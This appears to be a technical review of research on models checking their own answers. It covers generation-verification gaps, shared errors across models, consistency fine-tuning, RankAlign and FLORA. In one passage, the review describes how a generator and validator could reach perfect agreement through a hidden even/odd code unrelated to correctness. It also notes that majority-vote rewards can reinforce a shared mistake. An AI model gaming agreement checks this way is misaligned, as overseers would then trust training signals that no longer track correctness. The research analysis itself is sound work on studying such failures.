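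Even with these ratios, most of the kept solutions will be wrong if the generator is nearly always wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's own 72 solutions were entirely correct. If Sonnet 4 validated them itself at its average acceptance rates, it would keep about 32, and 12% of those would be correct. With GPT-5 as the validator, between 28% and 44% of the kept solutions would be correct. The 12% figure may be too high, because Sonnet 4's acceptance rates include solutions by other models, and validators often accept their own errors more readily.

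Acceptance rates for models from 2025 and earlier may be a poor guide to the rates for models from late 2026. GPT-4.1 accepted about 80% of the incorrect olympiad solutions, while GPT-5, released only months later, accepted at most 14%. A better validator may not increase the gain from self-checking, though, because the generator improves as well.

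## Whether checking adds information the generator lacks

A validator can improve training data only if its verdict adds information that the generator did not use in writing the answer. If agreement selects correct examples, validators must regularly add such information. If agreement mostly reflects whichever role is stronger, validators add it mainly when they are much better than the generator. If the two roles make the same mistakes, the verdict mostly repeats the generator's judgment, even when the validator is good at catching wrong answers from other sources.

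### Defining the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. Let *G*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that generator *G* answers question *x* with *y*. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if validator *V* accepts that answer and 0 if it rejects it. Filtering turns the generator's probabilities into

*G*<sub>V</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *G*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*),

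where *Z*(*x*) is the share of the generator's answers to *x* that the validator accepts. If *J* is accuracy averaged over all questions, then

gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G*<sub>V</sub>) − *J*(*G*).

Suppose a model answers one question 128 times and is right 64 times. If the validator accepts 48 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% across all the answers to 75% among the accepted ones, and the gap on that question is 25 points.

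Dividing by *Z*(*x*) gives every question the same weight after filtering as before, so the gap excludes any gain from dropping hard questions. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half, filtering raised accuracy by 10.5 points, but the gap is only 4.8 points. Li and colleagues' filter usually receives one answer per question, so it can also raise accuracy by discarding questions the model cannot answer. A small gap therefore does not rule out a larger gain from their filter.

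A validator can also produce a positive gap without adding new information. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40. A validator that accepts each answer in proportion to how often the generator writes it would keep 36 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy would rise to 69%, although the validator used only the generator's preference. To rule this out, researchers can compare the filter with taking the generator's most common answer.

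### What one round of checking added

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained on text but not yet to follow instructions. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once with each method. In the multiple-choice check, the score was the probability the model gave to "Correct". In the reasoning checks, the model wrote a justification and then gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Another method compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

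The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points for four Qwen-2 models. The math questions are grade-school word problems, the trivia questions come from the Natural Questions dataset, and the sudoku puzzles are 4-by-4. In the "all checks" column, an answer is kept only if it passes the multiple-choice check and both reasoning checks.

| Model | Math: accuracy | Gap: multiple choice | Gap: reasoning score | Gap: all checks | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
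|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

In math, the smallest models gained almost nothing from the reasoning checks. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve by checking themselves, but the 0.5B model gained 3.4 points from multiple-choice checks. These checks were less dependable, though, and with the same threshold they lowered the accuracy of the older Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points.

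The gap did not grow steadily with model size, partly because larger models had fewer errors to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on it. With the reasoning score, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the 0.5B model to 14.3% for the 72B model. It rose similarly with the computing power used in training across several model families.

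They also paired different models as generator and validator. The gap grew with validator size when the generator was fixed, and shrank with generator size when the validator was fixed. They attribute the shrinking gap to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. This fits the view that agreement mostly reflects whichever role is stronger, since the gain depends on how far the validator is ahead of the generator.

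Requiring several checks to pass usually increased the gap. For the 1.5B model, the multiple-choice check and the reasoning score together gained 7.7 points. Multiple choice alone gained at most 6.1 points at any of the four thresholds Song and colleagues report, so the choice of threshold does not explain the difference. The checks must have caught partly different mistakes, even though the same model gave all the verdicts. The 0.5B model was the exception. Its reasoning checks were nearly uninformative, and adding them to multiple choice slightly reduced the gap.

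Sudoku gives the clearest example of a check that adds information. Solving a puzzle requires search, but a completed grid can be checked by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. Filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest the models had seen many checks of math answers in training but few of sudoku grids.

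### Recognizing facts and filtering them

On trivia, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues had expected this, because producing a fact and checking it depend on the same knowledge.

Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their models could confirm facts before they could produce them. But they define the gap differently. When a model checks its own answers, they subtract the generator's accuracy from the accuracy of the verdicts. With the generator's accuracy *g* and the acceptance rates *t* and *f*, this difference is

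(1 − *g*)(1 − *f*) − *g*(1 − *t*),

the share of all answers that are wrong and rejected minus the share that are right and rejected. It can be negative when filtering helps. At the rates assumed earlier for Alpaca-30B's style transfer, the difference is −14 points, while filtering raises accuracy by 7.

The two findings are also compatible because a filter can only choose among answers that the generator writes. If a model recognizes the cure for a disease but never names it, checking its answers doesn't help. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages as a model sees a fact more often in training. At first it can neither confirm nor produce the fact, then it can only confirm it, and finally it can do both. A filter can help mainly near the end of the middle stage, when the right answer appears in some attempts but not all.

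Recognition can still be useful outside a filter. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if two people proposed different scores for a basketball game in the GPT 5.4 test, and one was correct, the model would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. This assumes that the model's two verdicts are independent.

But the wrong scores in that test were random alterations, and models find realistic mistakes harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a certain rank on the Billboard Hot 100 chart in a certain week. GPT 5.4 and the Gemini 3 models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the rank a week earlier or later. A generator that misremembers the chart would probably name a song from a nearby week, so the validator is weakest on the mistakes it would most often have to catch.

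### Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

A validator that accepts most of a generator's wrong answers may be bad at checking in general, or it may share that generator's mistakes. To separate these causes, Jin and colleagues asked six vision-language models questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh prompt.

The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. The reported averages imply that they accepted a little over 80% of their right answers, so acceptance had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15.

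Jin and colleagues then had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers, without naming the model that had written each one. After adjusting for some validators accepting more answers in general and some generators making more plausible mistakes, they found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A validator that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

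Some of this could be a general preference for familiar wording. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favored their own right answers by about 10 percentage points and their own wrong answers by about 18. The difference was 26 points for Gemma 4, but close to zero or negative for three of the other models. Even an equal preference for right and wrong answers would weaken a filter, because adding the same number of points to *t* and *f* moves their ratio toward 1.

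One remedy is to hide the proposed answer and have the model solve the problem again. When Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, whereas random errors would rarely recur. In a separate marking of 1,503 such cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Bias from seeing the original answer therefore does not fully explain the validator's errors. In most cases the model made the same mistake without seeing that answer, as the shared-mistakes view predicts.

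### Testing one visible difference

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, replaces the general question of whether an answer is right with a narrower question about the image. It applies only to answers that the validator has already accepted:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, which produces a rival answer.
2. Without seeing the image, the model turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about something visible. If one answer placed a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which lung contains the shadow.
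3. In a fresh prompt, the model looks at the image and answers only the neutral question, without seeing either of the competing answers.
4. In another prompt, the model sees this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The first answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

In the paper's comparison, the ordinary check accepted 73% of wrong answers, the best alternative 59%, and MirageCheck 40%. The abstract reports a 14.6-point improvement over the best alternative, but these averages imply 19 points. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers. The reported averages imply that it accepted about 62% of them, compared with about 84% for the ordinary check, and that its likelihood ratio was about 1.6, compared with about 1.15.

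The models' answers were right about 41% of the time. At that accuracy, filtering with the ordinary check would produce data that is about 45% correct. MirageCheck would raise that to about 52%, so nearly half of the kept answers would still be wrong. On the dataset MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck hardly improved the filter, because it cut acceptance of wrong answers from 76% to 42% but reduced acceptance of right answers by just as much.

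A further experiment tested whether the models needed relevant evidence or just more information. Five models judged statements about whether a marked box lay to the left or right of an image's center, or above or below it. Without help, they were correct 48% of the time. This rose to 57% when they were given the box's true position along the relevant axis, and fell to 44% when they were given its true position along the other axis, which does not settle the question.

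The repair depends on an image that the model can examine again. Some text tasks allow a similar check, because a validator can compare an answer with a passage, run a program, or recalculate the one digit on which two sums differ. On trivia questions, the model can draw only on its weights, so a narrower question will probably produce the same mistake.

Jin and colleagues' numbers are also a poor guide to how often a text model accepts its own errors because of the models and images involved. The models they tested were fairly small and open, and in a separate comparison false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

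### Frontier models checking their own proofs

The olympiad solutions collected by Pandit and colleagues allow a test on text with much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the individual steps of their own solutions. On most problems, each model's judgments were correct more often than its steps were. Accepting every step would have made the two rates equal, so on those problems the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. They could therefore recognize some errors they had made.

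The models differed in how well they checked their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the right steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it missed a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. This looks like the own-error effect in the medical study. But GPT-5 also missed the largest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to detect. Jin and colleagues' analysis adjusts for this possibility, but a comparison of only three models cannot show whether it explains the result.

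Weaker validators such as GPT-4.1 simply approved almost every step, right or wrong. Pandit and colleagues describe an open model that approved a proof in which Gemini showed that a claim held for one input and then assumed it held in general. The models that were best at finding errors also tended to be better at solving hard problems, so checking may require some ability to solve.

Pandit and colleagues scored validators by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. The score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it reasoned at length, but taking the majority of up to 16 of its quick judgments hardly changed the score. Apparently, the quick judgments repeated the same mistakes, and the longer check caught errors they had missed.

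Facts seem to be different from proofs, because a model can work through a proof's logic again but can't work out the score of a basketball game it doesn't remember. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not meaningfully change how accurately frontier models produced or checked facts.

### Would a different model be a better validator?

If a model misses its own mistakes when it checks its answers, a different model may catch them. Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped more when the validator was a different model from the generator's family than when the generator checked itself, and most when the validator came from another family. The gain fell as the two models' answers became more alike. Training models to reason at length also made them more useful as validators for models from other families.

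*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Choosing a validator from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap in errors, and that overlap may grow as models improve.

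Studies from 2026 have found the same pattern in quite different tasks:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one.
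- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash failed on the same stock-price questions more than twice as often as chance would predict, although both were over 90% accurate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error a second opinion could remove. They asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities and calculated each model's average error on each of 529 questions. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even with this shared tendency removed, the average errors of different models correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

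Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers, but no mixture was significantly better than the most accurate model in the study. They cannot say whether the overlap in the models' errors comes from similar training text, from the questions themselves, or partly from mistakes in the answer key. They turned off extended reasoning and tested no frontier models, so their results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

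Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less similar validator may help so little. When two validators judge the same false claims, the share that both accept depends on how often each validator errs as well as on how strongly their errors are correlated, as in the covariance formula for two judges.

The researchers applied the formula to 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of their analysis used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

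Making validators more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two validators each accept 21% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 10.4% of false claims pass both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each validator's false acceptance rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that validators from other families help most. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, neither model had written the claims, so the experiment did not test whether models tend to accept their own answers. A different validator may avoid that tendency and still share many false beliefs with the generator. It may also help because it is more accurate, which is the stronger-role explanation.

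### Separating weak checking from shared error

The false-acceptance rate alone does not explain why a validator fails. A validator might accept 60% of wrong answers because its threshold for "yes" is too low, because it cannot judge the task, or because it makes the same mistakes as the generator. To distinguish these causes, researchers need a marked sample of right and wrong answers from several generators to the same questions. Every validator should judge all of them, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and give a score as well as a verdict. The likely patterns are:

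| Cause | Accepts the generator's wrong answers | Accepts other models' wrong answers | Ability to rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Often | Often | High for all answers |
| Weak checking | Often | Often | Near 50% for all answers |
| Shared error | Often | Less often | Lower for the generator's answers |

The comparison with other models can miss errors that nearly all models share. It helps to also have the validator answer each question itself before it sees the proposed answer. If it answers correctly but then accepts a wrong answer, it had the necessary knowledge and did not use it in the check. If it gives the same wrong answer that it then accepts, the generator and validator share the error. Most of Jin and colleagues' marked cases are of this second kind. Of the new answers, 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it,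 8% were correct, and the rest contained a different or unresolved error.

Without an answer key, researchers can establish only a minimum for how often two models share an error. Gorbett and colleagues do this with pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses cases where both accept only the false claim, because these look the same as agreement on the true one. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% of jointly accepted claims false.

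A stricter threshold can correct a validator that accepts answers too readily, and longer reasoning or several different checks can improve a weak one. Correcting errors that the generator and validator share requires either evidence from outside the model, such as a calculator's result, a document or an image, or a validator shown to catch this generator's mistakes.

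## Whether training on the agreeing examples improves the model

Training a model on its agreeing examples can make the generator and validator agree more often, make them more accurate, and produce a gain in accuracy that lasts when researchers repeat the procedure. The first effect follows almost automatically, but it doesn't guarantee the other two.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-30B

The table shows the results of Li and colleagues' three rounds of consistency fine-tuning, averaged over the six tasks, in percent.

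| | Before | Self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 65.1 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Generator accuracy | 63.9 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| Validator accuracy | 79.9 | 81.1 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Training on the agreeing examples raised agreement by 29 points, while self-training slightly lowered it. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round, when the generator gained 12.4 points. It gained about one more in the second round and lost 3.6 in the third. The paper reports average gains of 14 points for the generator and 8.5 for the validator, but the validator's figure is from the third round, when the generator's gain had shrunk to 10.

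After three rounds, about 70% of the generator's total gain across the six tasks came from prompt prioritization, where its score doubled from 41.8% to 83.7%. GPT-4 graded the generator on that task, style transfer and harmful questions. On the other three tasks, which were scored against known answers, the generator averaged 8.2 points above its starting level after the first round but only 3.5 points above it after the third. Self-training alone had gained 1.2 points.

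The late decline comes from plan arithmetic. The generator's score on that task rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round, stayed at 62.5% in the second, and fell to 47.5% in the third. Agreement rose from 71.2% before training to 82.4%, 96.9% and 97.0% after the three rounds, and the validator's test accuracy stayed at about 96%.

These figures suggest that the validator was worse at judging the generator's answers than it was on the test. If it had been equally good at both, the two roles' accuracies before training would imply agreement of 71%, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 79%, 78% and 72% for the three rounds, but measured agreement was 19 points higher than this in the second round and 25 points higher in the third. For agreement to reach 97%, the validator must have accepted at least 94% of the answers the generator gave when asked for a right one.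 If fewer than half of those answers were right, as on the test, it accepted nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones.

The validator may have learned to accept the generator's mistakes, and it may also have lacked the information to detect them. The task is to change exactly one number, but the validator's prompt shows only the new expression and its claimed total, not the original equation. A generator that changed two numbers could get the right total and pass the check while failing the task. Li and colleagues don't report which kind of error became more common.

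The same split appears in a milder form on ordinary arithmetic. Between the first and third rounds, agreement rose from 82.6% to 96.5% and the generator's accuracy rose by about one point, but the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 82.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that users can choose a round according to how much they value consistency and correctness. Making that choice requires some marked examples, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

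### How agreement can rise without better answers

The format of the check affects agreement much more than it affects accuracy. In the main trivia experiment, the validator chose between two answers, and agreement rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. When Li and colleagues used a true/false question instead, agreement rose only from 51.3% to 54.5%. In both versions, the validator gained about four points of accuracy and the generator hardly changed.

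The generator and validator could also agree perfectly by using a code. For example, the generator could answer every request for a correct sum with an even number and every request for a wrong sum with an odd one, while the validator accepted only even numbers. They would agree 100% of the time, whether or not the sums were correct. Randomizing the request prevents a validator from scoring well by always saying yes, but it doesn't prevent such a code.

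Li and colleagues report no such code in arithmetic, but they found something similar in prompt prioritization. GPT-3.5's agreement was much higher than GPT-4's on that task because it often refused the conflicting request with a sentence that named its own persona. These refusals were acceptable responses, but they made the persona easy for the validator to identify. If Alpaca-30B learned to refuse in the same way, that would help explain how its agreement on the task rose from 49% to 98%.

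The improvement in agreement also carries over to new material. After training on one set of trivia questions, agreement on a different set was 86.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original model. Agreement was 87.1%, up from 65.9%, on 12 writing styles that were not in the training data, and 89.9%, up from 75.3%, on new categories of harmful questions. Self-training gained four points on the new styles and little or nothing on the other two tests. These results measure only agreement, so they don't show whether the answers to new material also improved.

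### Smaller models

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows each score, in percent, before and after consistency fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Agreement | Generator | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 50.4 → 86.4 | 39.3 → 36.9 | 53.9 → 62.3 |
| 7B, plan arithmetic | 52.9 → 77.9 | 14.6 → 19.6 | 76.3 → 72.7 |
| 7B, prompt prioritization | 58.3 → 64.8 | 46 → 50 | 84.4 → 90.8 |
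| 7B, question answering | 68.5 → 75.6 | 62.6 → 50.4 | 59.8 → 75.3 |
| 7B, style transfer | 60.7 → 82.2 | 61.2 → 59.8 | 63.1 → 75.4 |
| 7B, harmful questions | 58.1 → 71.2 | 73.3 → 79.6 | 82.4 → 85.1 |
| 13B, prompt prioritization | 45.7 → 70.1 | 69 → 71 | 54.3 → 63.2 |

Agreement rose in all seven cases, but in four of them one of the roles got worse. After training, the 7B model's two roles agreed on arithmetic 86% of the time, although nearly two thirds of the generator's sums were wrong. The earlier measurements of the training data suggest that filtering had barely improved the accuracy of those sums.

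Li and colleagues emphasize that the average of the generator and validator scores improved throughout. In question answering, however, that average rose by less than two points because the validator gained 15.5 points and the generator lost 12.2, which left the trained model worse at answering questions than the original.

Self-training results are available for two of the 7B tasks, and they are mixed. In style transfer, both self-training and consistency fine-tuning lowered the generator's score, but consistency fine-tuning left it four points above self-training's 55.8%. On harmful questions, self-training raised the validator's score to 89.9%, almost five points above consistency fine-tuning.

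### Filtering or labeling

Filtering discards the pairs on which the generator and validator disagree. Li and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps every pair and puts a label in front of it to show whether the two agreed. After training, they always gave the model the agreement label, hoping it would respond as it had in the agreeing pairs.

The labeled version reached an average agreement of 69.1%, compared with 85.9% after one round of filtering and 63.4% with self-training. The gap between labeling and filtering was largest in prompt prioritization, where labeling reached 53% and filtering 87%. In style transfer, labeling came within about eight points of filtering. Li and colleagues speculate that the labeled version uses some of the model's capacity to learn what disagreeing pairs look like, but they say the exact reason is unknown. They compare the two versions only by agreement,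 so labeling might still have preserved useful answers that the filter lost.

### Training one role to follow the other

Consistency fine-tuning treats both halves of an agreeing pair as correct. Another approach trains one role to rank answers in the same order as the other. RankAlign, which Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the validator to match the generator's ranking.

It works on pairs of questions with proposed answers. Let *w* be the validator prompt for the answer that the generator finds more probable, and *l* the prompt for the less probable one. Training minimizes

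loss = −log σ(β[log *p*(Yes | *w*) − log *p*(Yes | *l*)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. The loss is small when the validator is more inclined to say "Yes" to *w* than to *l*. In the earlier example of olives and poodles, RankAlign would push Gemma-2-2B's validator to accept that olives are fruit more readily than that poodles are mammals, because the generator finds the first answer more probable. Nothing in the loss depends on whether either claim is true.

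On Gemma-2-2B, RankAlign raised the correlation between generator and validator scores from 0.76 to 0.94 for category membership, with little loss of accuracy. On trivia, the correlation among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but both roles got much worse. The share of correct answers the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The generator's mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second, fell from 52.8 to 9.6. RankAlign is meant to change only the validator, but the two roles share weights, so the generator changed too. The Llama models in the same study kept most of their generator accuracy.

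Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to learn the validator's ranking. For category membership, where Gemma's validator was already excellent, the generator's mean reciprocal rank more than doubled, from 19.4 to 43.1. The correlation rose less than with the main version, to 0.87. The version that produced the most agreement therefore didn't improve the answers the most. In trivia, even the reverse version lowered the generator's score, to 17.0.

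### FLORA and its labels

The team's 2026 method, FLORA, also moves the generator toward the validator. For two answers to the same question, let *y*⁺ be the one that the validator rates clearly higher and *y*⁻ the other. The main part of the loss is

loss = −log σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)),

where *s* is the generator's score after one of the two corrections for common phrases described earlier. When Rodriguez and colleagues left the correction out of training but kept it in testing, the generator's AUROC on Python programming fell from 94.2% to 87.9%.

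FLORA also uses labels that mark some answers as correct or wrong. It trains the generator to make answers labelled correct more probable, and the validator to give the right verdict on labelled answers. It also drops a labelled answer from a comparison when the validator has ranked it the wrong way, so an answer labelled wrong never serves as the better one. Part of FLORA's improvement may therefore come from these labels and not from aligning the generator and validator.

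Rodriguez and colleagues compared FLORA with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on labeled examples, RankAlign's type of loss, and a version of consistency fine-tuning. The table gives the generator's AUROC in percent. Each FLORA figure is the better result from two versions, one for each correction.

| Task and model | Before | Supervised | Consistency fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
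| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 58.7 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Programming, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Programming, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Consistency fine-tuning produced one of the largest gains in the table and by far the largest loss. On programming, it raised Qwen's generator from 65.7% to 92.6%, although supervised training without the filter reached 94.1%. The largest loss was Gemma's drop on instruction following, described earlier. That test set had only 20 prompts, but the drop is several times larger than the reported uncertainty. Training on agreeing examples also did not make Gemma's two roles agree, since the correlation between them fell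 from 0.36 to almost zero.

FLORA's results depend heavily on the choice of correction. On instruction following with Gemma, it reached 85.1% with one correction and 60.8% with the other, nearly as low as consistency fine-tuning. A developer without marked examples would not know which to use.

### A different kind of agreement filter

These comparisons do not test the filter that Li and colleagues proposed. Both papers by Rodriguez's team compare the roles' scores with an average, so answers that score low in both roles count as agreement. Li and colleagues' filter has no equivalent, because it keeps a rejected answer only when the model was prompted to give a wrong one.

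The candidate answers can also come from models other than the one being trained. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses for instruction following, and a dozen models, from GPT-3.5 to small open ones, wrote the programs. Filtering other models' answers by agreement may catch mistakes that a model would miss in its own work, but it may also keep text unlike anything the model being trained would write.

Labels make the comparison even less direct. Rodriguez and colleagues describe their consistency fine-tuning as supervised training on the agreeing subset, and in their supervised training the generator learns only from answers already marked correct. In that case, the filter can only remove correct answers that one of the roles underrated. This cannot make the generator's data more accurate, and it may remove the most useful answers. That would explain why the filter led to a worse generator in all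 six rows of the table.

The RankAlign experiments on trivia support the same conclusion. Every answer in that training set was correct, so the filter had no errors to remove, and Gemma-2-2B's generator scored 59.3 with and without it.

The filter did help one validator, Gemma-4-31B's on programming. It was right 71.4% of the time before training, 79.6% after supervised training, and 88.2% after training on the agreeing subset, matching FLORA. But the model's generator scored almost ten points lower than the one trained without the filter.

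These generator scores all measure how well a model ranks a fixed list of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any effect on the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. A higher AUROC in this table therefore doesn't guarantee that users would get better answers.

### Why later rounds add little

Song and colleagues measured how the generation-verification gap changes when a model repeatedly trains on answers it has accepted. They tested four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on grade-school math, and the validator reasoned briefly before each yes/no verdict. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four sizes. With the multiple-choice check on the 7B model, the gap almost disappeared after one round.

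The definition of the gap partly explains this. Applying the same verdicts a second time changes nothing, because the first round already removed the rejected answers. If a model learned the filtered distribution perfectly and its verdicts stayed the same, the gap would be zero after one round. In practice, training is imperfect, and a validator that reasons before answering can reach different verdicts on the same answer, so a second or third round can still remove some errors.

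A small gap therefore means that the validator no longer distinguishes the right answers from the remaining wrong ones, of which there may still be many.

Some of the first-round improvement was also unrelated to checking. The 7B and 14B models became more accurate than the filtered data they had trained on, and Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting. The models had been losing marks for correct answers in the wrong format, and training taught them the right one. Li and colleagues designed their self-training control to subtract this kind of improvement.

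### Losing rare correct answers

Repeated training also narrowed the range of correct answers that the model could find. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. The 7B model's pass@k rose from round to round for small *k* but fell for large *k*.

Training on the agreeing examples can make a model better on some questions and worse on others. For example, a model might answer one question correctly in 60% of attempts and another in only 10%, with a wrong answer being its most common response to the second. If the validator accepts only the most common answer to each question, and the model learns to always give that answer, it will always be right on the first question and always wrong on the second.

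| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one attempt | 35% | 50% |
| Average pass@32 | 98% | 50% |

After training on the agreeing examples, the model gives better single answers, but it no longer produces a correct answer that used to appear in nearly every set of 32 attempts. Later rounds of filtering cannot recover that answer.

Song and colleagues tested whether the validator's mistakes caused pass@k to fall at large *k*. It did not fall when they filtered with an answer key, but it still fell when they used the much larger 72B model as the validator. A stronger validator therefore does not prevent the loss if it sometimes accepts a wrong answer and the generator then settles on it. The loss matters most for methods that generate many answers and look for a good one, including further rounds of consistency fine-tuning.

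### A filter trained on the data it filters

The argument about repeated verdicts assumes that the validator learns nothing new between rounds. A validator can improve by learning from many other examples, even when all of them come from the same noisy source. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, used this idea to build search engines for tasks with at most eight human-made examples:

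1. FLAN, a language model with 137 billion parameters, reads a document and writes search queries that the document should satisfy. It does this for up to a million documents, with eight queries for each.
2. A small search model trains on all of these pairs, good and bad.
3. The same search model then runs every query. A query stays in the data only if the document it came from is the top result.
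4. The search model continues training on the queries that remain.

Dai and colleagues report that the filter in step 3 removed a substantial share of the queries and significantly improved search results. The improvement surprised them, since the search model had trained on the errors it was supposed to remove.

The likely reason is the one behind Blum and Mitchell's theorem on co-training. A vague query such as "what happened next" matches thousands of documents, so the search model cannot learn to link it to any one of them, whereas specific queries follow patterns that recur across the data. The filter would still miss systematic errors. One task is to find counterarguments to a given argument. If FLAN regularly wrote supporting arguments instead, the search model would learn to retrieve those, and the filter would keep them.

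The method also used some human labels, because Dai and colleagues chose the strict top-result rule by testing on MS MARCO, a large search dataset with human judgments.

### Agreement as a reward

Agreement can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which updates the model step by step, whereas a filter only selects from existing answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar, et al., 2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model generated 32 solutions to each math problem. Each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusted the model's weights to increase the reward, and the adjusted model generated the next batch of solutions.

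A reward for matching the majority answer compares the generator's answers only with each other, whereas a validator is prompted to judge an answer. The majority answer is often right, so the reward is useful at first, but a model that makes the same mistake in most attempts is rewarded for it.

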